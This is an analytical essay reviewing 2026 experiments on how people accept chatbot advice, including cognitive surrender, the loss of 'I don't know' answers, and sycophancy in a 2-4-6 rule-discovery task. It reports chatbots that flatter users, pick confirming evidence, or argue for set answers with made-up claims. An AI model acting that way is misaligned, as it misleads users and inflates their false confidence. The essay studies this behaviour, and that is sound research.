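These averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. They consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

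When participants received wrong advice, they followed it about four times out of five, but the wrong answer was also the one that tempts people who work alone. Participants gave the chatbot's wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where it had one (0.528 × 0.798), yet their accuracy fell by only 14 points. On the simplest reading, about a third of those wrong answers replaced a right one, and the rest came from people who would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. Because Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before the chat, they measured acceptance rather than belief revision, and they cannot tell whether a person gave up a right answer or already had the wrong one.

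Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Some of that rise was justified, because people with the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, averaged over good and bad advice, which was 5 points more than people without it. Their overconfidence therefore grew less than their confidence, from about 20 points to 26. Confidence did not reliably fall among those who happened to face more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related loss of doubt, which persists when people are rewarded for accuracy.

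### A time limit, then money and feedback

Study 2 gave 485 people access to the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which served as the baseline. About half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Contrary to Shaw and Nave's prediction, the time limit did not increase reliance on the chatbot. People under time pressure opened the chat on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for the others, and the two groups followed its wrong answers about equally often (72.3% and 74.6%, respectively).

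The time limit mainly made people worse at the puzzles. Accuracy on the unassisted puzzle was 32.6% with the limit and 46.9% without it, with late answers counted as wrong. Correct chatbot advice more than offset this drop. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy under the time limit was 71.3% with correct advice and 12.1% with incorrect advice.

Study 3 tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. About half of its 450 participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious in general.

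Even so, they still followed the wrong answer in 58% of the cases where they had asked for help. The gains also look less impressive beside what the same people could do alone:

| Study 3 | Unassisted puzzle | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Loss from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

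Financial incentives and feedback made people much better at solving puzzles in general, so they had more to lose from bad advice. There is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced that loss. However, each person did only one unassisted puzzle, and the difference in loss between people who did and did not receive them could easily be chance. The incentives and feedback always came together, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

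Participants in Study 3 rated their confidence after each puzzle. Their confidence averaged 82.2% when the chatbot was available and 77.5% when it was not, and was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They solved 74.4% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right and 37.7% when it was wrong, so they were overconfident by roughly 8 and 44 points, respectively. They were still more often right when they felt surer.

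Across all three experiments, the odds of a right answer were 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. The difference looks smaller in percentages. In Study 1, for example, accuracy slightly more than doubled, from 31.5% to 71.0%.

### Who followed wrong answers

Trust in AI was the most consistent predictor of whether people followed the chatbot. In Study 1, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a three-question trust scale had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer once they had asked for help. In Study 2, trust also predicted following the chatbot.

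In Study 1, fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, seemed to protect people from following wrong answers. Each extra standard deviation on a two-minute test cut the odds of doing so by about three quarters. In Study 2, it made no reliable difference to whether people followed the chatbot. Need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, had weaker effects. In Study 1, people who scored high on it used the chatbot less and did better when it was wrong, but they were not reliably more likely to reject a wrong answer after asking for one.

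In the pooled analysis, all three traits affected how closely people's accuracy followed the chatbot's, and trust had the largest effect. However, participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles. Someone who had relied on the chatbot for most of the session without knowing it had been wrong might well have reported more trust as a result.

### Telling surrender from offloading

Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing part of a mental task to a tool, such as a calculator or a satnav. Shaw and Nave distinguish offloading, in which a person stays in charge of the reasoning, from surrender, in which the person adopts the AI's judgement as their own. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave says that people who surrender do not recognise that they have handed over the decision. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language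 Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also adopts the distinction and describes surrender as the point where the AI's output replaces the user's judgement instead of supporting it.

Shaw and Nave could not directly observe whether someone was surrendering or offloading, so they inferred it from answers on trials where the person had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. By this count, 73.2% of these trials were surrender and 19.7% were offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one.

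This method classifies people by their answers, without measuring how they reached them. Someone who worked hard at a puzzle, read the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered. Someone who ignored the chatbot's answer and solved the puzzle alone counts as having offloaded. People who copied right answers without thinking do not appear at all. Under time pressure the share of offloading fell by about 12 points, but about 8 of those points came from people who rejected the wrong answer and then failed to find the right one. The 73.2% is best read as the rate at which people followed wrong answers they had asked for, since it does not show how many of them had stopped thinking.

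### Whether following the chatbot was a mistake

The main objection to calling this behaviour surrender is that it makes sense to follow a source that is usually right. Suppose a woman solves half of these puzzles on her own and believes from experience that the chatbot solves 90% of them. She can expect to raise her accuracy to 90% by following it.

She should usually defer even when her own answer is different. If each puzzle has only one tempting wrong answer, and her mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, then:

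P(chatbot right, given that they disagree) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now suppose she enters an experiment that secretly makes the chatbot wrong on half of the trials. If she always follows it, she gets every puzzle right when it is right and every puzzle wrong when it is wrong. Overall she scores 50%, exactly as she would have done alone. If she consults it on half of the puzzles, as the real participants did, and solves the rest herself, her accuracy is:

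- chatbot right: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75
- chatbot wrong: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

In Study 1, participants' accuracy was 0.71 with good advice and 0.315 with bad advice. Shaw and Nave treat this gap as the signature of cognitive surrender, but a person with sensible beliefs would have shown an even larger one. Her confidence should also rise. She would expect to be right 90% of the time on the puzzles where she asked the chatbot and 50% on the others, which averages 70%. That is a rise of 20 points over her unassisted level, compared with about 12 points in the experiment.

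Shaw and Nave concede that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. Wharton Executive Education applies this especially to structured, well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. Short puzzles with a single right answer fit that description rather well, so the concession seems to cover Shaw and Nave's own experiments.

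The objection has limits of its own. It depends on the woman having no good reason to prefer her own answer on the puzzle in front of her. If she has worked it through and is 95% sure, then the chance that the chatbot is right when it disagrees with her falls to about 0.32:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32

She should then keep her own answer. It's also unclear whether participants expected the chatbot to be right 90% of the time, because Shaw and Nave measured trust with a general rating scale rather than estimates of the chatbot's accuracy.

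### When checking pays

Sensible trust does not mean never checking. A check is worth making when:

chance of error × loss avoided × chance of catching the error > cost of checking

Leaving aside the lottery ticket, a participant in Study 3 could earn 20 cents for a right answer. If she thinks the chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and that she would correct half of its errors, checking an answer is worth 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 cent. If she values her time at $12 an hour, a 30-second check costs her 10 cents. Even if she knew the chatbot was wrong half the time, the check would be worth only 5 cents, less than it costs. A five-second check costs less than 2 cents, so it would be worthwhile at a 50% error rate but not at 10%.

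Checking matters much more for a medical question. Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong drug dose only 2% of the time, a mistake would do harm equivalent to $10,000, and looking the dose up would catch 80% of mistakes. Looking it up would then be worth $160 and take perhaps a dollar's worth of time. People who got used to accepting puzzle answers would make a serious mistake if they treated drug doses the same way. Shaw and Nave's experiments don't test whether anyone does this.

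The same formula can account for most of the differences between participants. People with high fluid intelligence can check quickly and are more likely to catch an error. People who enjoy thinking find checking less tedious, and people who trust AI think errors are less likely. Incentives increase the loss that people avoid by catching an error, and participants can learn from feedback that errors are common. All of these differences would appear if participants were sensibly weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, so they are weak evidence that people had given up their judgement.

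### What survives the objection

Wrong advice left people less accurate than they would have been alone, and they were about as confident with wrong advice as with right advice. Both findings hold whether or not people had good reason to trust the advice. Their confidence therefore gave them little warning on the puzzles where the advice was wrong.

In Study 1, people rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they had asked for but only 7.3% of the right ones, so some of them must have been checking. These results do not show that people accepted answers without scrutiny.

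People in Study 3 kept following wrong answers after feedback had exposed some of them, which is the hardest result to reconcile with the objection. But they had little to learn from. Suppose someone has seen only ten chatbot answers, nine of them right. If she then sees six more and three are wrong, the chatbot has still been right 12 times out of 16, or 75%. That is well above the 64.2% accuracy of participants who had incentives and feedback but answered on their own. Someone who had seen a longer run of good answers should revise her opinion of the chatbot even more slowly.

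As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the experiments or a formal reply to them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test, a set of four experiments, again in single sittings. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, logic, probability and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was always a language model that was instructed to argue for a predetermined answer and allowed to make things up. Participants knew that the adviser might be wrong.

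In the first four discussions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often participants then adopted its answer.

| Fifth question | Feedback after each discussion | Model right four times | Model wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
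| Participant was right and felt sure | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant was right and felt sure | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on a model that had been wrong four times, as the reasonable-trust account predicts. They also tended to start with high trust and lose it when they saw errors, instead of building trust as they saw correct answers. Without feedback, four wrong answers made no reliable difference to how much people relied on the model.

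People in the second experiment noticed at least some of the model's errors, even without feedback. In the early discussions, they were already less willing to accept false answers than true ones. Afterwards, they said that the model that was always wrong had made more incorrect statements than the model that was always right. Yet they followed both equally on the last question. If they had been unable to tell that the model was wrong, they would have had no reason to trust it less. But a person who doubts several of an adviser's answers should trust the next one a little less, and these people apparently did not. This is better evidence of over-reliance than Shaw and Nave's experiments provide, though the comparison of early discussions was exploratory. Participants had also been wrong themselves on half of the early questions, which gave them some reason to distrust their own doubts.

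Other researchers have begun to use the term "cognitive surrender" for different behaviour. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, analysed ten years of records from a mathematics platform. Word problems are easier to paste into a chatbot than graph problems. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. Time did not show this fall in supervised tests, but the odds of answering word problems correctly in those tests fell by about 25% relative to graph problems, with a plausible range of 2% to 44%.

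Rismanchian and colleagues call this a population-level sign of cognitive surrender. Their records cover years of ordinary use, which a single-sitting experiment cannot, but the study compares successive groups of students, and the records do not show who used a chatbot. A student who pastes in a problem to finish homework may not care whether the answer is right. The results are good evidence that students skipped practice but provide little evidence about whether they believed false claims.

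### Whether the results call for a "System 3"

Shaw and Nave present cognitive surrender as part of a larger theory. Many psychologists divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman made the division famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Shaw and Nave add System 3, or "artificial cognition", for reasoning done outside the brain by an AI system. They define it as external, automated, data-driven, and dynamic, meaning that it responds to the user during the interaction.

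The theory describes several ways a person can reach an answer. In offloading, they deliberate, get help from the AI (System 3) and fit the result into their own reasoning. In surrender, they consider the problem briefly and intuitively, then adopt the AI's answer. On "autopilot", they give the problem to the AI and relay its answer without thinking about either. The AI can also prompt deliberation, for instance by contradicting a person's first hunch.

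This is a useful vocabulary, but the older theory can explain the same results. A person might trust the chatbot on instinct, which is System 1, or decide that the puzzle isn't worth the effort, which is System 2. An answer key with misprints could produce much the same pattern, and Shaw and Nave did not compare the chatbot with any other source of advice. According to Wharton Executive Education, Shaw argues that AI is new because a human expert knows one field, is not always available and shows signs of doubt. These differences between the advisers could well make people defer more often, but they do not show that the person taking the advice is thinking in a new way.

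In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, some participants had a conversation with the AI, while others received only a one-line hint from it, with no reasons. Those given hints adopted the AI's answers much less often (17% against 42% on the last question). With feedback, however, a good record raised the hints' success from 6% to 25%. On the main measure, the benefit of a good record was not reliably smaller for hints than for conversation. This suggests that people were learning how much to rely on a cue, as they might with a weather forecast.

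The fourth experiment compared a language model with human advisers and gave everyone feedback. People ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the humans 65% of the time. On the last question, the model's success rate was 90% when it had a perfect record and 55% when its record was mixed, but an adviser's record made no reliable difference for the humans. This is the best evidence that people treat AI advice differently. However, the model's messages were about four times as long, and the human advisers often defended true answers with false statements, so the model's arguments may simply have been better.

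A rival proposal, "System 0", puts AI before intuition, where it filters and arranges information before a person starts to think about it. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as part of the self, says that System 0 still lacks direct empirical validation. The same is largely true of System 3. To test System 3, researchers would need to find something people do with AI answers but not with equally good answers from a person or a book.

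## Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", is called judgement suspension, and it is often the best response for someone who is unsure. Shaw and Nave recorded whether people solved a puzzle, but not whether they would rather have left it unanswered. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, published in July 2026, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether access to an AI makes people less likely to suspend judgement. They ran five online experiments with 3,132 people, who each took part in a single sitting.

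### Six questions about films

Every participant got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They typed their answers and could write "I don't know" or leave the box blank. Some could also get an answer from an AI.

The AI was Step 3.5 Flash, a model from StepFun. Online text seldom mentions details this small, so a model that learned mostly from text tends to invent them. Step's answers put a boar, a crocodile or a wolf on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, but the right answer was a sea monster or a griffin. Marcoccia and colleagues wanted the advice to be wrong because it is usually sensible to stop saying "I don't know" after getting a reliable answer.

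Newer models did much better on the same questions. In examples the researchers collected on 9 July 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered five of the six correctly by the study's lenient answer key, though neither identified Monica's car. A participant who copied GPT-5.5 every time would have scored 83%, about three times what people scored alone. The experiments therefore measure how people respond to bad advice, not how often an AI gives it.

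### Fewer refusals and fewer right answers

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the six questions with or without access to the AI. Those without access suspended judgement on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those with access. The AI failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment as Study 1b, with 310 new people and three recorded answers per question. Whenever a participant asked for advice, one of the three appeared at random. This time, participants suspended judgement on 44% of the questions without the AI and 3% with it.

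Study 2, with 812 people, added payments and confidence ratings from 0 to 100. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. Studies 3 and 4, with 843 and 853 people, kept the payments and dropped the ratings. Participants in these studies also got a reminder of the payments at every question, in case people in Study 2 had forgotten them. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

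| Study | Payment for accuracy | Suspended, no AI | Suspended, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
| 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

The AI's advice must have led some people to give up an answer that they knew or could have worked out. In the unpaid half of Study 3, the share of right answers fell by 17 points, while the share of wrong answers rose from about 41% to 88%. The share of right answers could not have fallen if people had used the AI only where they would otherwise have written "I don't know". This is an inference from group averages. Nobody answered before seeing the advice, so the experiments do not identify who changed their mind.

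Unpaid participants may have got even their few right answers from the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues describe all 18 of the AI's recorded answers as incorrect, but two match the answer key at least in part. The AI gave the turtle in *Momo* as green, and the key accepts "green". It gave the *Beckham* uniform as white with blue trim, and the key accepts "white". Someone who copied every answer would have scored 6% to 11%, depending on how they typed the uniform's colours. Unpaid participants with the AI scored 7% to 11%.

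In Study 2, participants with the AI greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Without AI or payment, average confidence was 29.6%, close to the 27.6% of questions people got right. Unpaid participants with the AI were 75.9% confident on average but got 10.0% right, so they were overconfident by 66 points. Among paid participants, the AI raised average confidence from 37.7% to 73.5% and overconfidence from 4 points to 56.

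Press accounts have combined figures from different experiments. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that suspension fell from 44% to 3% and accuracy from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. The suspension figures come from Study 1b, and the accuracy figures come from the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4 combined. The confidence figures come from Study 2, where suspension fell only from 17% to 1%. The article also compares the 8% suspension among paid participants in Study 3 with the 44% from Study 1b instead of the matching figure, 41%. The OECD's *AI Advice Reduces Human Judgment and Accuracy, Increases Overconfidence* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, repeats the suspension and accuracy figures side by side.

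### What payment changed

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people more willing to suspend judgment by saying "I don't know", and that access to the AI would blunt this effect. The second part of the prediction failed in all three studies. Without the AI, payment raised suspension by 4, 9 and 5 points, and only the increase in Study 3 was larger than chance would easily produce. With the AI, the increases were 0.4, 6 and 6 points. Payment also did not weaken the AI's effect. In Study 3, for example, the AI lowered suspension by 30 points among unpaid participants and 33 points among paid ones.

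The researchers conclude that payment and the AI acted largely independently, but that conclusion depends on measuring effects in percentage points. In Study 3, payment multiplied the odds of suspending judgment by about 5 with the AI and by about 1.5 without it. On the odds scale, payment made more difference when the AI was available, which is the opposite of the prediction. Neither scale is clearly right when one of the rates is close to zero.

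Payment also changed how people used the AI. Requests for advice fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. Accuracy with the AI rose in every study and doubled in Study 4. Participants in Study 4 could not avoid seeing the advice, so they must have rejected more of it.

This is hard to explain entirely as reasonable trust. A person who believes the AI is nearly always right should ask it at least as often when right answers earn money. These people asked less often, so some of them probably had doubts that they acted on only when money was at stake. They might instead have looked the answers up elsewhere, which the researchers did not record. But paid participants without the AI had the same reason to look things up, and their accuracy did not improve in Studies 3 and 4.

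Even so, the paid participants did badly. If p is the chance that an answer is right, giving it is worthwhile only when:

10p − 10(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.5

In Study 3, paid participants earned money for right answers, lost money for wrong ones, and lost nothing for writing "I don't know". Without the AI, they got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, a loss of about 3 cents over six questions. With the AI, they got 16% right and 76% wrong, a loss of about 36 cents.

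### More confidence or a lower threshold

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that when a fluent answer is available, people set a lower threshold for how sure they must be before they respond. A simpler explanation is that the AI made people surer without changing their threshold. Suppose a woman answers only when she is at least 50% sure. On her own she is 35% sure that the uniform was red, so she declines to answer. The AI's answer makes her 75% sure that it was yellow, so she writes "yellow" without having lowered her threshold.

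The averages fit this explanation. Paid participants with the AI were 73.5% confident, and someone that confident expects to gain 4.7 cents by answering. They were overconfident, but answering made sense given how confident they were. To find out whether the AI also changed how confident people needed to be before answering, researchers would have to compare how often equally confident people decline to answer with and without it. Study 2 collected confidence ratings after every question, but the published results give only averages.

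It is harder to say whether participants should have been less confident. They did not know which model they were using, the published procedure mentions no feedback, and each person saw at most one of the three conflicting answers to a question. It's natural to expect a chatbot to know about films, and better models did know most of these details. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable. But only the researchers knew how poor its advice was.

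Asking about confidence may have reduced suspension. Among unpaid participants without the AI, the suspension rate was 17% in Study 2, which asked for confidence ratings, and between 32% and 44% in the other four experiments. The researchers suspect that the rating encouraged guessing. This seems plausible, since someone who can mark a guess as 10% sure has less need to write "I don't know". But participants were not randomly assigned to rate their confidence, so the difference could have another cause. If a rating scale can halve suspension, a low rate doesn't always mean that people think they know the answer.

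The scoring also matters, because the researchers counted blanks and random typing as suspending judgment and a hesitant "green?" as an answer. Some of the blanks probably came from people who did not want to make the effort, and an AI gives them something to copy. Such copying cannot be the whole explanation, because people copying only to get through the survey would have had little reason to report 76% confidence.

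### Whether the source has to be an AI

None of the five experiments offered advice from a person, a search engine or a book. Any ready answer, even a card with "yellow" printed on it, might therefore have had the same effect. Marcoccia and colleagues interpret their results as "epistemia", their term for the tendency to accept AI output without verifying it because it is plausible and well formed. All the recorded answers were fluent, so the experiments cannot show whether fluency mattered.

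The researchers also find the deference striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate. That comparison is not quite fair, because people may keep an estimate they have already given, and many of the film participants probably had no initial answer.

Jones and colleagues compared AI and human advisers and found that people agreed with the AI more often, but their participants had to pick one of two answers and could not decline. Their first experiment suggests that the jump in confidence isn't limited to film trivia. Participants discussed five reasoning questions with the model, and for the last one the researchers chose a question that the participant had been unsure about. Average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

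*Access to the Internet influences our willingness to answer questions*, an older paper by Risko and his co-authors, found what looks like the opposite. They asked people trivia questions, such as the capital of France. Participants who had to look up any answer they did not know were less willing to say they knew an answer than participants who could move on.

The two results are compatible because declining to answer had different consequences. In Risko's experiment, saying "I don't know" was how people got to search for the answer. In the film experiments, people could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to decline. Asking the AI for help is also a way of admitting uncertainty. Unpaid participants in Study 2 asked it about 91% of the questions, while those without it declined to answer only 17%. Many people may have recognised that they were unsure, then stopped feeling unsure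 once they had an answer.

### Answers that nobody asked for

People had to request the advice in the first four experiments, and those who ask for an answer may be more willing to accept it. Study 4 suggests that asking makes little difference. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, unpaid participants suspended judgement on 1.2% of the questions, compared with 1.7% in Study 3, where participants had to request it.

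Unrequested answers are now common in web search. Google, for example, places summaries called AI Overviews above the ordinary results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 popular searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. They then compared 98,020 individual claims from the overviews with the cited pages. About 4% of the claims conflicted with the cited page, and another 7% did not appear in the text they could retrieve, though some of those may still have been true. Trusting these overviews is much safer than trusting Step 3.5 Flash about films.

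In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), Xu, Dash and colleagues showed mock search pages on four debated health topics to 2,004 people, again in a single sitting. The pages had an AI summary stressing benefits, one stressing harms, or no summary. The summaries shifted attitudes in the direction they stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only those stressing harms reliably affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Because the comparison pages had no summary, the extra one-sided information may have mattered more than the fact that an AI had written it.

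Evidence from everyday searching covers a longer period but does not measure beliefs. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people to install a browser extension for two weeks. The extension hid the overviews from a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. Those who could see it were also a third more likely to click on nothing, and were no more satisfied with their searches. People who open fewer sources have fewer chances to notice that an answer is wrong. But someone who already has a correct answer may not need to open any, and clicks do not show whether the answer was correct.

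### Habitual use

In its account, The Next Web claims that people who use AI products are learning never to say "I don't know". The film experiments compared people who had the AI with people who did not, over six questions, with no unassisted test afterwards, so they did not test learning. The effect could even weaken with longer use, since ordinary users sometimes discover that an answer was wrong.

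Reliance on advice can fall even without such discoveries. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which participants made a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI, without ever learning whether they or the AI had been right. The advice was always sound, yet people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted less of it as the decisions went on. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the advice against one's own judgement.

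For another group, the AI withheld its advice on randomly chosen decisions, and participants knew that it advised selectively. In this group, self-rated experts' acceptance of the advice declined less. People with little confidence in their financial knowledge tended to accept less of the advice when the AI sometimes withheld it. Chatbots that say "I don't know" more often may therefore make some users more willing to accept the remaining answers and others less willing.

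## Testing a hypothesis with a chatbot that agrees

People often bring a chatbot a hunch instead of an open question. A man who suspects that coffee gives him headaches may ask whether coffee causes headaches, and the reply will probably contain facts that fit his suspicion. Language models tend to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic chatbot can mislead someone without stating anything false, by selecting true facts that support what they already suspect.

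In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) worked out how such a selection should affect a careful reasoner. They then tested the prediction on 557 people, each in a single sitting that typically lasted about five minutes.

### The 2-4-6 task

The experiment adapts a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical participant guessed "numbers going up by two", tried 8-10-12, heard that it fitted, and became more confident. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that only 6 of the 29 participants got the rule right the first time they announced one, and 21 eventually did. Those who more often tried triples that broke their own guess tended to find the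 rule sooner.

Psychologists took this as evidence of an irrational confirmation bias. In 1987 Klayman and Ha gave a more forgiving account, which *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) summarises. Trying an example that fits your guess is a real test if the example might break the rule. Suppose a woman guesses "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "going up by two". She tries 1-5-9, hears "no", and learns that she was wrong. If she instead guesses "going up by two" when the rule is "any increasing numbers", every triple that fits her guess also fits the rule, so she hears "yes" each time. She can discover her mistake only by trying a triple that breaks her guess.

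In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, the true rule was "all three numbers must be even." A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the triples, so participants could not mislead themselves by choosing poor tests. In each of three rounds, they saw a triple, typed their guess at the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The first triple was always 2-4-6, and the chatbot supplied the next two after the participant had stated a guess.

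### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

The model describes someone who revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule. She has seen a first example, d0, and now sees a second, d1. For each possible rule h:

p(h | d0, d1) ∝ p(d1 | h) × p(h | d0)

She multiplies how likely she already thought each rule was by how well that rule predicts the new example, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the examples come from the true rule and she is considering that rule, she will settle on it after seeing enough of them. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d1 from examples that fit her own guess.

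Suppose she is considering two rules, "even numbers going up by two" and "any even numbers", and gives each a probability of 0.5. Triples that go up by two are certain under the first rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they turn up half the time under the second. She guesses the first rule, and the chatbot gives her three triples that fit:

P(guess, given three examples) = (0.5 × 1³) / (0.5 × 1³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.5 / 0.5625 ≈ 0.89

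Her confidence in her guess rises from 0.5 to 0.67, 0.80 and then 0.89, even if the true rule is "any even numbers". An impartial source that drew its triples from that rule would have had a seven in eight chance of showing her at least one that didn't fit her guess.

Her arithmetic is correct and every triple does fit the rule, but she is mistaken about how the chatbot chose the examples. If she knew that it would pick a triple going up by two whichever rule was true, she would treat each triple as equally likely under both rules, and her probability would stay at 0.5. This error differs from credulity, which is believing false statements or accepting weak arguments. It also doesn't depend on fluency, since 8-10-12 would mislead her just as much in clumsy prose.

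If 100 people were in her position and 50 guessed each rule, many agreeable examples would leave all of them nearly certain, but only 50 would be right, the same number as at the start. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that, averaged over everyone, beliefs do not move towards the truth. The proof assumes that how often people state a guess matches how likely they think it is. If everyone instead stated the guess they thought most likely, the group would drift towards whichever rule started out ahead, whether or not it was true.

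### What people did with a real chatbot

Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned participants to five versions of the chatbot.

| Chatbot | How it chose new triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To break the participant's guess but fit the rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instruction, except to praise and validate the participant | 11.8% | below +9.5 |
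| Confirming | To fit both the guess and the rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified | No instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The unmodified chatbot hindered discovery at least as much as the openly agreeable one. Its users found the rule half as often, though with roughly 100 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. Batista and Griffiths also describe the unmodified chatbot as comparable to "explicitly sycophantic" prompting, by which they mean the confirming version, which selected examples to fit the guess, not the version that flattered people.

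The evidence on discovery is weaker than the table suggests. The confirming and disconfirming chatbots did not differ reliably, although the researchers had predicted they would. The unmodified chatbot did worse than the disconfirming one, but only by a one-sided test that narrowly reached the usual threshold. The unmodified and confirming chatbots tested as equivalent, but the test allowed a difference of 11.9 percentage points either way. That margin covers discovery rates from 0% to nearly 18%, including the disconfirming chatbot's 14.1%.

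Random triples had a much clearer advantage, 23.6 points over the unmodified chatbot, although this comparison was exploratory. More people dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating. If a similar share gave no final guess and would all have failed, the group's discovery rate would still be about 25%.

Strict marking may explain why the disconfirming chatbot helped so much less than the random one. Someone who saw 2-8-14 could sensibly conclude "even numbers in increasing order", which counted as wrong because it added a requirement.

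The results for confidence are stronger. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one. However, most of the difference between the groups came from people losing confidence when a triple contradicted their guess, so sycophancy did harm in this experiment mainly by keeping people from seeing such triples. The unmodified chatbot raised confidence by only about 5 points, while random triples lowered it by 57.

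### Certainty after agreeable conversations

Political opinions are a harder test than number rules, because people have usually held them for years. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 3,285 people briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with a chatbot. Chatbots instructed to validate people's views made their attitudes more extreme and more certain, while those instructed to challenge people's views made their attitudes less extreme and less certain. Participants regarded the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, so they would have had difficulty correcting for the validating chatbots' slant.

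To separate the effects of facts and validation, the third experiment had some chatbots supply facts about the topic and others just agree or disagree (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This is good support for Batista and Griffiths' account that the choice of evidence matters more than the warmth of the reply.

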